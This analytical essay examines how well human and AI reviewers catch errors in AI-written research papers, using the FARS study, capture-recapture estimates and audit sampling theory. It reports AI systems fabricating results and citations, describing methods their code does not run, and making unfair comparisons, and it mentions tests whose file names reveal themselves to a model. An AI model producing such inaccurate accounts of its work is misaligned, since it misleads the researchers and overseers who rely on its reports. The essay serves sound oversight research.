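The study also had no comparison group that read only the manuscripts, so it cannot show how much the code and logs helped. The volunteers gave the FARS papers an average rating of 3.23, while an automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave them 5.00, but people may be stricter than that program with or without the code. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It found that 117 other AI-written papers scored lower with AI reviewers that saw the code and logs than with the manuscript-only program.

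### What the reviewers reported

Reviewers recorded a formal integrity violation in 47 reviews (16.7 per cent), covering 39 papers (27.9 per cent). Analemma then had Claude Opus 4.6 sort the comments in all the reviews into eight types of failure. By the model's count, 124 reviews (44.0 per cent) described at least one type, so at least 77 reviews described a failure without recording a violation.

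| Failure | Example | Reviews that describe it | Of these, reviews with a formal flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design | An unequal comparison, or hidden unfavourable runs | 64 | 22 (34%) |
| Internal inconsistency | The abstract and a table give different numbers | 37 | 19 (51%) |
| Language or reasoning | Confident claims without evidence | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Invented method or baseline | The paper describes one model and the code runs another | 22 | 20 (91%) |
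| Fabricated result | No file contains the reported number | 21 | 16 (76%) |
| Fabricated or misused citation | The cited work does not exist or does not support the claim | 16 | 13 (81%) |
| Mathematical or logical error | A proof assumes its conclusion | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| False novelty | The paper presents a known result as new | 5 | 1 (20%) |

A careful reader can catch several of these failures without the code or logs, for example by checking the manuscript for contradictory numbers or looking up references online. Invented methods and fabricated results are the failures that most clearly require the code and logs to detect. Reviewers described invented methods in 22 reviews and fabricated results in 21. Some reviews may have described both, so the number that described at least one is between 22 and 43.

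The last column counts the flagged reviews that described each failure, whether or not the flag was for that failure. It adds up to 98, although only 47 reviews carried a flag, because many of those reviews described several failures. For example, a review that flagged an invented reference and also complained about an unfair comparison would count in both rows.

### Why highly rated papers have fewer flags

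Reviewers who gave a paper a low rating were far more likely to record a violation. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Analemma reports.

| Rating | Reviews | Reviews with a flag | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 10 | 43.5% |
| 2 | 121 | 27 | 22.3% |
| 4 | 88 | 9 | 10.2% |
| 6 | 50 | 1 | 2.0% |

Analemma concludes that violations are concentrated in the weakest papers. This is plausible because a project that went badly wrong might produce both an unconvincing paper and numbers that don't match any file. But reviewers who liked a paper may also have spent less time searching its code. In the orthopaedic experiment by Emerson and colleagues, reviewers found fewer errors in the version of a trial report with a positive result, although the errors were equally recognisable in both versions.

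All 50 reviewers who gave a 6 mentioned some weakness in the experiments. However, a reviewer can complain about too few data sets after reading only the manuscript, so such a complaint does not show that the reviewer opened the logs. Those who gave a 6 were less confident in their judgements than those who gave a 0, averaging 3.46 on a five-point scale compared with 4.30.

The rating may also result from the flag. A reviewer who finds that a result is fabricated will probably give the paper a 0 or a 2, however good it looked before. This alone could produce much of the pattern.

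A fairer comparison would use one reviewer's flags and a different reviewer's rating of the same paper. If better papers have fewer problems, flags should be rare on papers that the other reviewer rated highly. Ninety-five papers had two or more reviews, and Analemma has released all but six of the reviews, so other researchers could test this.

### Whether reviewers caught the gravest failures

Analemma says the most serious failures that a reader can verify in the code were "reliably caught". Its evidence is that most reviewers who mentioned an invented method, a fabricated result or a false citation also recorded a violation. This shows that reviewers took such failures seriously once they noticed them, but it does not show how often they noticed them.

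Nobody has a complete list of the failures in these papers, so nobody knows how many reviews dealt with a paper whose code ran a different method from the one described. Twenty-two reviews mentioned this failure. If 200 reviews dealt with such papers, those 22 would be 11 per cent of the reviews that should have mentioned it. If only 25 did, they would be 88 per cent. In both cases, 20 of the 22 would carry a flag, as in the table.

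### An estimate from overlapping reviews

The overlap between reviewers gives a rough idea of how much they missed, as it would for the referees of the First Proof solutions. If reviewers caught nearly every violation, then when one flagged a paper, its other reviewers would usually flag it too. Analemma does not report such an estimate, so the one below is calculated from its published totals.

Of the 140 papers, 45 had one review, 48 had two and 47 had three. The 47 flags fell on 39 papers, so only eight were repeats. The flags would have fallen on only about 23 papers if every reviewer had flagged every flawed paper, and on about 42 if they had been distributed at random over all the reviews. The actual number is much closer to the random figure.

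Let *f* be the share of papers that contain a violation, and *s* the chance that a reviewer of such a paper flags it. A review then carries a flag with probability *f* × *s*, which gives the first equation:

*f* × *s* = 47/282

A flawed paper with two reviewers escapes both with probability (1 − *s*)², and one with three reviewers escapes all of them with probability (1 − *s*)³. The expected number of flagged papers gives the second equation:

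39 = *f* × [45*s* + 48(1 − (1 − *s*)²) + 47(1 − (1 − *s*)³)]

Eliminating *f* with the first equation gives 47*s*² − 189*s* + 48 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.27, which makes the share *f* about 0.61. On this estimate, about 86 of the 140 papers contained a violation, and reviewers flagged fewer than half of them. A flawed paper with three reviewers would have had a 39 per cent chance of receiving no flag.

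The 27 per cent is close to the 29 per cent of planted errors that reviewers found in the first *BMJ* paper, but the *BMJ* figure is a share of individual errors, while *s* is the chance of flagging a paper that may contain several. If each flawed paper had two violations and a reviewer was equally likely to notice either, a 27 per cent chance of flagging the paper would mean only about a 15 per cent chance of noticing each one. But reviewers may have noticed violations and recorded them only as weaknesses, in which case *s* understates what they saw.

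### How far to trust the estimate

Ecologists use the same model to estimate how many ponds contain a species when observers sometimes overlook it. *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) used it to estimate that 49 per cent of 32 Maryland wetlands had American toads, compared with the 34 per cent where observers had found them. For the FARS papers, the model more than doubles the observed share, from 28 to 61 per cent, so the result depends much more on the model's assumptions. In simulations, MacKenzie and colleagues found that the estimates were generally unbiased when the chance of detection was above 0.3. The chance of detection for the FARS papers is slightly below that.

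The small number of repeats is a more immediate problem. There could easily have been a few more or fewer by chance, which would change the estimate considerably. The table shows how much the estimate changes under different conditions.

| Condition | Chance of flagging a flawed paper (*s*) | Share of papers flawed (*f*) |
|---|---|---|
| As published, 47 flags on 39 papers | 27% | 61% |
| The 47 flags had fallen on 35 papers | 43% | 39% |
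| Every paper contains a violation | 17% | 100% |
| Ten flags were false, each on a sound paper with no other flag | 35% | 37% |

The third row predicts that reviewers would flag about 42 papers, only three more than they did. The data are therefore consistent with every paper containing a violation and reviewers noticing about one in six.

The calculation assumes that no flags were false alarms, and the fourth row shows what happens if some were. False flags on sound papers will seldom coincide, so they reduce the overlap and make reviewers look less sensitive, and the papers more flawed, than they are. Miller (2011), in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, says that ecological methods have dealt mostly with missed animals and less with reports of species that were not there.

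At least one flag is hard to judge from the published record. *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a FARS paper about processing long texts with less computation. Most of the language model's layers use only a recent stretch of the text, while a few use all of it, and the paper proposes a way to choose those few. Its three reviewers gave it 6, 6 and 4, among the best sets of ratings in the study, but one of them flagged a problem in its files.

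Analemma later posted the paper as a preprint, with a statement that its human authors had verified the references and confirmed that all the results came from running the code. This is good evidence against invented numbers, but it would not settle a complaint that the code made an unfair comparison. For example, the paper takes four of its five baselines from another publication and runs the fifth with a setting other than its usual one, as stated in the paper. Analemma does not explain in its summary what the reviewer objected to. The flag may have been mistaken, or the other two reviewers may have missed a real fault.

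The model also assumes that reviewers of the same paper find violations independently and that all flawed papers are equally easy to flag. If some violations are more obvious than others, reviewers will tend to flag the same ones, and the extra overlap makes *s* too high and *f* too low. The same could happen if several reviewers asked the same language model to look for faults, although most reviewers reported using these models only to polish or summarise text.

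Reviewers chose their own papers, so differences in their skill or strictness could have distorted the estimate, which random assignment would have prevented. If strict reviewers tended to choose the same papers, the overlap would again be too large. Letting reviewers choose could also have made *s* look too low, if flawed papers attracted fewer reviewers and so had fewer opportunities for repeat flags.

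Software engineers have made estimates of this kind since 1992, using the overlap between inspectors' findings to estimate how many faults an inspection missed, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that the method underestimates the remaining faults because real inspections do not fully meet its assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that with fewer than four inspectors, no model is accurate enough and the underestimate is substantial. These studies counted separate faults in one document, whereas the FARS calculation pools flags from 140 papers. But no FARS paper had more than three reviewers, and differences in how hard faults are to find would cause an underestimate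 here too.

A researcher could use the released reviews to make a better calculation by counting how often two reviewers of the same paper reported the *same* fault, and checking each reported fault against the code to remove false alarms. This would give a separate estimate for each kind of failure. The estimates would still be rough, since only 21 reviews described fabricated results, for example.

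### Faults that never enter the estimate

A fault that no reviewer could recognise produces no flags and no overlap, so the model counts the paper as sound. The 61 per cent therefore covers only papers with violations that reviewers could have noticed, and adding more reviewers with the same training would not reveal the rest.

Other faults are visible in the code, but reviewers find them only if they ask the right question. Mao's *How Is FARS, The Fully Automated Research System?* (April 2026) examined a FARS paper, "Cap-and-Spill". Some language models divide their work among specialised components called experts, and the paper claimed a faster way to send tokens, or small pieces of text, to these experts. The ordinary method reserves space for the largest possible load, 43 tokens per expert. Cap-and-Spill sends each expert up to 16 tokens first and any overflow in a second step.

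Mao could not see where the improvement came from. The second step would still need space for the other 27 tokens, so the two steps together would reserve as much space as before. He gave the code and his objections to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reported that the second step had space for only 16 tokens, so the program silently dropped any others. It attributed the whole gain in speed to three defects in the program for the ordinary method, which made the comparison unfair. Mao did not report rerunning the experiment, so this diagnosis rests on his reasoning and the model's analysis of the code.

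If the diagnosis is correct, a reviewer could have checked every number in the paper against the logs and found no discrepancy, because the baseline really did run slowly. To find the problem, she would have had to ask why the new method was faster, which she could have done from the manuscript alone, and then read the code for *both* methods.

Other faults take much less expertise to notice. Chen and colleagues used a coding agent to check 30 FARS papers and found at least one contradicted claim in three of them. One of these claims was the altered number mentioned earlier, a gain that no file in the repository supported. A reviewer who opened the results file and found the right line would have seen the discrepancy.

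Three papers in 30 is far below the estimate of 61 per cent, but the two figures do not necessarily conflict. The coding agent checked only numerical results and figure labels, while the volunteers could also flag false citations and flawed experimental designs. With a sample of 30, the true share of papers with contradicted claims could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 per cent. The agent may also have missed some contradictions.

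Analemma could measure its reviewers' sensitivity directly by planting known faults in some of the papers and repositories. For example, it could change a number in a manuscript so that it no longer matched the results file, or replace the method in the code with a simpler one. Reviewers would need to know that this might happen, and the company would have to correct the altered papers before releasing them.

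To compare AI errors with human ones, reviewers would also have to audit human-written papers in the same way. In *Science or Slop?*, Lee and colleagues (2026) have already matched 143 FARS papers with human-written papers that address similar problems and were accepted at leading venues. They used the pairs to study how the papers' reasoning fits together, but volunteers could audit both papers in a pair if the human authors have released their code and logs. The human papers had already passed peer review and the FARS papers had not, so simply comparing the number of faults found would favour the human authors. Planting the same kinds of fault in both would allow a fairer comparison of how often reviewers notice them.

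## What low sensitivity does to checking a sample: a worked audit

Few institutions could give every AI-written paper the kind of audit Analemma asked of its volunteers. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46 per cent of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Institutions could save effort through *sampling assurance*, which means checking some of the work and drawing a conclusion about all of it. The reliability of that conclusion depends on how often reviewers notice the errors in the papers they check.

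### A hundred papers and no errors reported

Suppose an institute has 10,000 AI-written papers. It draws 100 at random, its reviewers examine them for one kind of error, and they report none. Let *p* be the prevalence of the error and *s* the reviewers' detection sensitivity, and assume for now that they raise no false alarms. Each paper in the sample then leads to a report with probability *p* × *s*, so the chance that all 100 papers lead to none is

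(1 − *ps*)¹⁰⁰

If 10 per cent of the papers contain the error and reviewers notice it 30 per cent of the time, the chance that they find no errors in a sample of 100 papers is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on the prevalence, *p*, is the highest value at which a clean sample would still turn up one time in 20. Setting (1 − *ps*)¹⁰⁰ equal to 0.05, where *s* is the probability that reviewers notice the error, gives *ps* = 0.0295, so the bound on *p* is 0.0295 divided by *s*.

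| Detection sensitivity | Upper bound after 100 clean papers | Upper bound after 1,000 clean papers | Clean papers needed for a bound of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.3% | 99 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 1% | 332 |
| 0.05 | 59% | 6% | 1,996 |
| 0.02 | None | 15% | 4,992 |
| 0 | None | None | No number is enough |

With a sensitivity of 0.02, a sample of 100 would come back clean 13 per cent of the time even if all 10,000 papers contained the error. If the sensitivity is unknown, a clean sample limits only *ps*, the product of prevalence and sensitivity. A prevalence of 3 per cent with perfect reviewers fits the result just as well as a prevalence of 100 per cent with reviewers who notice 3 per cent of the errors.

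Gusev and Bernal Neira are in a similar position. They have found no major scientific error in the part of their agents' output that they have checked. To turn this into a bound, they would need to have chosen that part at random and to know how often they would have noticed a major error. They say that for some results they may lack the time or the ability to decide what deserves trust. They have released the output unedited, so others could draw a random sample from it.

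### What a larger sample cures

A larger sample reduces the risk that the reviewers happened to draw only sound papers. It can also make up for low sensitivity, but only if the sensitivity is above zero and the institute knows roughly what it is. With a sensitivity of 0.05, the reviewers need about 20 times as many papers as perfect reviewers would. If they cannot recognise the error at all, they would learn nothing about it even by reading all 10,000 papers.

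Even at a sensitivity of 0.3, reviewers miss most of the errors. If 1,000 of the 10,000 papers are faulty and the reviewers read all 10,000, they will catch about 300 of the faulty ones and pass the other 700.

For a clean sample of *n* papers and a sensitivity of *s*, the bound is roughly 3/(*ns*), so doubling the sensitivity lowers it about as much as doubling the sample. Suppose the reviewers have 100 hours. If they spend one hour on each of 100 papers and notice 10 per cent of the errors, a clean result gives a bound of about 30 per cent. If they spend four hours on each of 25 papers and notice 60 per cent, the bound is about 19 per cent.

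Financial auditors have separate names for these problems. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator (PCAOB), defines *sampling risk* as the possibility that a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than the same test applied to every item would. This risk shrinks as the sample grows. *Nonsampling risk* covers everything else, including using an unsuitable test and failing to recognise a misstatement in a document the auditor has read. Such a failure would make the auditor's test ineffective "even if he were to examine all items".

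The current wording of the PCAOB standard, which an amendment will replace in December 2026, says that planning, supervision and good practice can make nonsampling risk negligible. An appendix to an earlier version assumed this risk was negligible, which amounts to setting *s* to 1. That assumption may be reasonable when accountants compare an invoice with a ledger, but it is not reasonable for reviewers of scientific papers, since even the best group in the *BMJ* trial found only 37 per cent of the major errors.

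The standard also covers items the auditor cannot examine because documents are missing. She should ask whether treating them as misstated would change her conclusion and, if it would, look for another way to test them. In an audit of whether code matches text, the same rule would suit papers without code.

### Correcting the count for imperfect reviewers

Reviewers usually report some errors, and the institute then has to project them to the whole collection. The PCAOB standard gives an example in which an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items, finds overstatements of $3,000, and multiplies by 20 to get $60,000. This projection assumes she found every overstatement in the sample. If she found only 30 per cent of them by value, the projection should be $200,000.

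False alarms push the count in the other direction. Rogan and Gladen dealt with both problems for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which warns that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the correction step by step. Let *r* be the share of papers in which reviewers report an error, and *f* the share of sound papers in which they raise a false alarm. Reports come from faulty papers that reviewers catch and from sound papers that they wrongly flag, so

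*r* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Collecting the terms with *p* gives *r* − *f* = *p*(*s* − *f*), and therefore

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The invented reviewer in the first section had a sensitivity of 30 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and she reported an error in 20 of 200 papers, or 10 per cent. Correcting for both rates gives (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.30 − 0.05), or 20 per cent, which is the true prevalence and twice the share she reported.

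The correction becomes unreliable when the sensitivity is not much higher than the false-alarm rate. Suppose reviewers report errors in 6 of 100 papers and have a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. The table shows what the institute would conclude for different sensitivities. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample, even if the institute knew both rates exactly.

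| Detection sensitivity | Estimated prevalence | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | 8 points |
| 10% | 50% | 30 points |
| 7% | 80% | 48 points |
| 5% | 133%, which is impossible | |
| 2% | No estimate, because the formula divides by zero | |

The last row describes reviewers who flag faulty and sound papers equally often, as the experienced reviewers did with altered and genuine biomedical images. Their verdicts can't be used to estimate how many images were altered, even with a correction.

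In practice the institute would also have to estimate the two rates, which adds uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues use a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 per cent, tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arises because the false-alarm rate came from only 32 people without the virus, one of whom tested positive.

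The correction does not help with the clean audit, in which reviewers reported no errors. If their false-alarm rate is assumed to be zero, the estimated prevalence is zero for any sensitivity above zero. If their false-alarm rate is assumed to be 5 per cent and their sensitivity 30 per cent, the estimate is minus 20 per cent. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible estimate means the assumed rates do not fit the data. Reviewers with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would almost certainly have objected to something in 100 papers, even if every paper were sound. The reviewers in the audit were probably more reluctant to report errors than they were in the test that measured their rates. If so, they probably noticed or reported fewer real errors too.

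Suppose an institute's reviewers report 6 errors in 100 papers and raise no false alarms. If the institute uses the 29 per cent detection rate from the first *BMJ* paper, the estimated prevalence is 21 per cent. If its reviewers actually notice only 10 per cent of the errors that AI systems make, the estimate is 60 per cent. Edwards and colleagues require rates that are "transportable" to the study in question, and consider the lack of suitable rates perhaps the largest barrier to using the method. Rates for human errors in clinical trial reports meet that condition only if AI errors are equally easy to notice, which is in dispute.

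### Two kinds of error in the same papers

Now suppose that 5 per cent of the institute's papers contain a familiar error, such as a wrong statistical test, and reviewers notice it 60 per cent of the time. Another 30 per cent contain an unfamiliar error, such as a test file whose name reveals to the model that it is being tested, and reviewers notice it 1 per cent of the time.

| | Familiar error | Unfamiliar error |
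|---|---|---|
| Papers in the sample that contain it | 5 | 30 |
| Reports expected | 3 | 0.3 |
| Chance that nobody reports it | 5% | 74% |

In about three audits out of four, the reviewers will report only familiar errors. The institute divides the three reports by the sensitivity of 60 per cent and concludes that 5 per cent of its papers are faulty. That figure is correct for the familiar error but leaves out a problem six times as common.

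If the developers remove the familiar error from their system before the next audit, the reviewers will probably report nothing, although 30 per cent of the papers will still be faulty. The institute would see the number of reports fall from three to zero and might wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

Reviewers notice about 9 per cent of errors across both kinds. In principle, the institute could divide the number of errors they notice by this average sensitivity and get roughly the right total. Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2023) found that such an average works well if researchers measure it on a simple random sample of the cases they want to count. Here, that would mean finding every error in a random sample of the AI-written papers, including the errors that reviewers normally overlook, and if anybody could do that reliably, the institute would not need the correction.

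### Errors that reviewers seldom meet

Reviewers may also be more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching for rare targets performed very badly. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report that the miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent.

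Experience does not remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it in professional bag screeners, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies of radiologists and drivers. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an extreme case, in which players of a search game looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of the targets that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent.

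How specifically a target is defined can also affect how often people miss it. In *How did I miss that?*, a laboratory study of how radiologists miss unexpected findings, observers looked for specific and broadly defined targets in the same images. When the broadly defined targets were rarer, observers missed 37.5 per cent of them but only 5 per cent of the specific ones. The difference disappeared when the broadly defined targets were four times as common. A reviewer who looks for both wrong sample sizes and "anything odd about the code" has a similar task.

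*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The analysis distinguished between how well people can tell targets from other things, which psychologists call d′, and how much evidence they want before they report a target. Rarity had no reliable effect on d′, but it made people want much more evidence. For example, someone who catches 84 per cent of targets and mistakenly reports 16 per cent of non-targets could become more cautious, and then catch 50 per cent of targets and mistakenly report 2 per cent of non-targets. Their d′ would be about 2 in both cases, but their detection sensitivity, as defined here, would fall by 34 percentage points.

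The size of this shift is uncertain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that some studies with weak results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift was larger when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks instead call more things targets as real targets become rarer. Reviewers seldom learn whether they were right, so the laboratory results may overstate the effect on them.

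Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses were hasty responses, which people corrected when they had the chance. Chen and Howe point out that the chance to correct a response did not help in more difficult searches. A reviewer who spends hours on a paper is unlikely to miss an error through a hasty response, but she may well become less watchful after 50 sound papers.

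All these experiments used images, so they are only indirect evidence about scientific papers. If the effect also occurs with papers, it matters most to an institute that wants to confirm that an error is very rare. To show that fewer than one paper in 1,000 contains the error, perfect reviewers would have to check about 3,000 papers and find none. Reviewers with the game players' sensitivity of 27 per cent would have to check about 11,000, more than the institute has. The effect is also another reason not to use sensitivity figures from planted-error trials. Every *BMJ* paper contained 14 planted errors, so reviewers met errors far more often than they would in a mostly sound collection.

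### Planting errors to measure sensitivity

The institute could measure its reviewers' sensitivity by planting errors in some of the papers they receive. Suppose it plants 40 and the reviewers report 12, or 30 per cent. With so few planted errors, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 18 to 45 per cent, which puts the bound from the clean audit between 7 and 16 per cent. This estimate is much better than none, but only if the planted errors are about as hard to notice as the real ones.

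The experimenter largely decides how hard planted errors are to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. His first errors were so basic that language models soon got top scores. He then made the errors harder, partly by deleting information whose absence a careful reader would notice, and no single system found them all in the final test. He does not know how closely his errors resemble those in real papers, or how common each kind is.

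Litvak considers estimating the true number of errors of each kind from the ones reviewers find. If reviewers catch 10 per cent of one kind, the true number is about ten times what they report. This is Rogan and Gladen's correction, applied to each kind separately and assuming no false alarms. He notes that it fails for any kind that no reviewer can catch, because there are no reports to scale up.

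Planted errors can also change how reviewers behave. Chen and Howe tested planted targets as a possible improvement to breast screening, with students and other young adults searching artificial images. In one arrangement, two people viewed every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person viewed each image and the time saved was spent on extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4 to 44 per cent. In the experiment with the more realistic targets, people found more of the targets in the original images when the extra images were added, but they also raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell targets from other things was about the same in both arrangements.

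An institute that measures sensitivity in a separate test full of planted errors may therefore overestimate the sensitivity of its ordinary audits. It would do better to plant errors in the audit itself, at a realistic rate, and measure false alarms in the same papers.

Planting more errors will not necessarily make reviewers better at finding unfamiliar ones. Chen and Howe describe an earlier experiment in which frequent decoys helped people find a rare target only if both belonged to the same category. A common tool helped them find a rare tool, but a water bottle that appeared in 44 per cent of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1 per cent. Airports plant images of weapons in scanned luggage, but CREST, a British research centre on security threats, warns that these images may not look real enough to make threats seem more common. It is even harder to plant a convincing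 example of an AI error that nobody has yet recognised.

### Second reviewers and shared blind spots

Two reviewers may miss errors independently, or they may tend to miss the same ones. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, distinguished these cases by showing people the same images twice and counting the targets each person missed both times. The misses were almost entirely random when the letters were clearly visible, but with faint letters, people missed some of the same targets again.

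Their model also works for two different reviewers. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the shares of errors that each reviewer misses, and *m*₁₂ the share that both miss. The share *b* that neither could find, however often they looked, is

*b* = (*m*₁₂ − *m*₁*m*₂) / (1 − *m*₁ − *m*₂ + *m*₁₂)

If each reviewer misses 70 per cent of the errors and 60 per cent get past both, then *b*, the share that both always miss, is 0.11/0.20, or 55 per cent. Each reviewer misses a third of the remaining 45 per cent by chance. The table compares the effects of adding reviewers of each kind at the institute.

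| Reviewers per paper | Errors found, independent misses | Errors found, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 40% |
| 3 | 66% | 43% |
| 10 | 97% | 45% |

Ten reviewers would lower the upper bound after a clean sample from 10 to 3 per cent if they missed errors independently, but only to 6.6 per cent if they had the shared blind spot. Chen and Howe report that in baggage-screening experiments, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

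The institute can calculate *b* only with planted errors, because otherwise nobody knows how many errors both reviewers missed. The overlap estimate for the FARS reviewers had the same limitation. To reduce *b*, the institute needs reviewers who know different things or receive different materials, such as one with the manuscript and another with the logs.

### Pooling AI reviewers

In Litvak's test, the best single AI reviewer, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the general-purpose language models caught 91, and two commercial review tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so using different systems helped more than rerunning one.

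Still, all 11 entries in Litvak's table missed the same seven errors out of 100. If they had missed errors independently, all 11 would have missed only about one error in 6,500 (the product of their miss rates). Some entries are versions of the same model, which explains part of the overlap, but all seven errors were also omissions, meaning information that Litvak had deleted.

In one paper, he had removed the statements about preregistration (a public record of the planned analysis) and about whether the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without them, a reader cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. The remaining text contained no errors, and no system mentioned the omission. Litvak cites earlier research in which models struggled to identify deleted passages even when given the original document.

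Auditors have the same difficulty with transactions that a company never recorded. According to the PCAOB standard, sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones, so the auditor should start from a source that includes them. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, she can sample shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the accounts. Reviewers could similarly look for unreported experiments by sampling experiments from an AI system's logs and checking whether each appears in a paper.

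Litvak did not measure false alarms. The systems in his table produced 3,641 comments on ten papers, including duplicates and possibly correct remarks about errors in the originals. At five minutes per comment, a person would need about 300 hours to assess them all. Litvak also used a language model to decide whether a comment matched a planted error, and he checked only some of these decisions by hand. The systems date from March to June 2026, so newer ones may miss fewer errors.

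### Checking every paper by machine

Automated checks are cheap enough to apply to the whole collection. The general-purpose models in Litvak's table cost about $2 per paper in total, or roughly $20,000 for the institute's 10,000 papers, excluding the cost of assessing their comments. Checking every paper would eliminate sampling risk, but it would leave nonsampling risk unchanged, since a model that fails to detect missing statements in one paper will probably fail to detect them in all 10,000.

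Narrow mechanical checks are more dependable. Software can look up every reference, if people confirm what it flags, and Lean can check every step of a formalised proof. A simple program can compare each number in a table with the results file. But the institute should not assume that a paper that passes is sound. If the checks remove nearly all invented references and mismatched numbers, the remaining errors will mostly be of other kinds, such as an unfair comparison or a formal statement that differs from the paper's claim. People should then spend their time on those errors and measure their sensitivity to them.

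Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should individually examine any item for which they cannot justify the sampling risk, and sample only from the rest. The institute could likewise fully review every paper that supports a medical treatment or a decision to release an AI system, because these papers are too important to leave to sampling.

### What a sample can still do

Checking a sample with low sensitivity is a poor way to certify a collection, but it can reveal kinds of error that nobody knew to look for. Suppose that 5 per cent of the papers have a program that silently replaces missing data with synthetic data, as in the hospital example, and that reviewers notice this 20 per cent of the time. In a sample of 100 papers, the chance that at least one reviewer reports the problem is 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). After one report, the institute can search all 10,000 programs for the same pattern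 and find most of the roughly 500 affected papers.

For this purpose, the reviewers should record how each error arose as well as count it. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should similarly consider the nature and cause of misstatements, and discovering fraud ordinarily has wider implications than discovering an error. An institute looking for new kinds of error might also prefer a few very thorough reviews to many quick ones, because a quick review is likely to find only the kinds reviewers already know.

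Random checks can also deter careless or dishonest submissions. If the institute checks 10 per cent of papers and its reviewers notice 30 per cent of errors, an author with one faulty paper has a 3 per cent chance of exposure. An author who submits 50 faulty papers has a 78 per cent chance that the reviewers will catch at least one, so the checks are most likely to expose people who produce faulty papers in bulk. They deter authors only if authors cannot predict which papers the institute will choose and exposure has consequences they want to avoid.

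When an AI system makes mistakes unintentionally, the prospect of an audit puts pressure on its developer rather than on the system. The developer may respond by making the system more accurate or by removing only the errors that auditors report.
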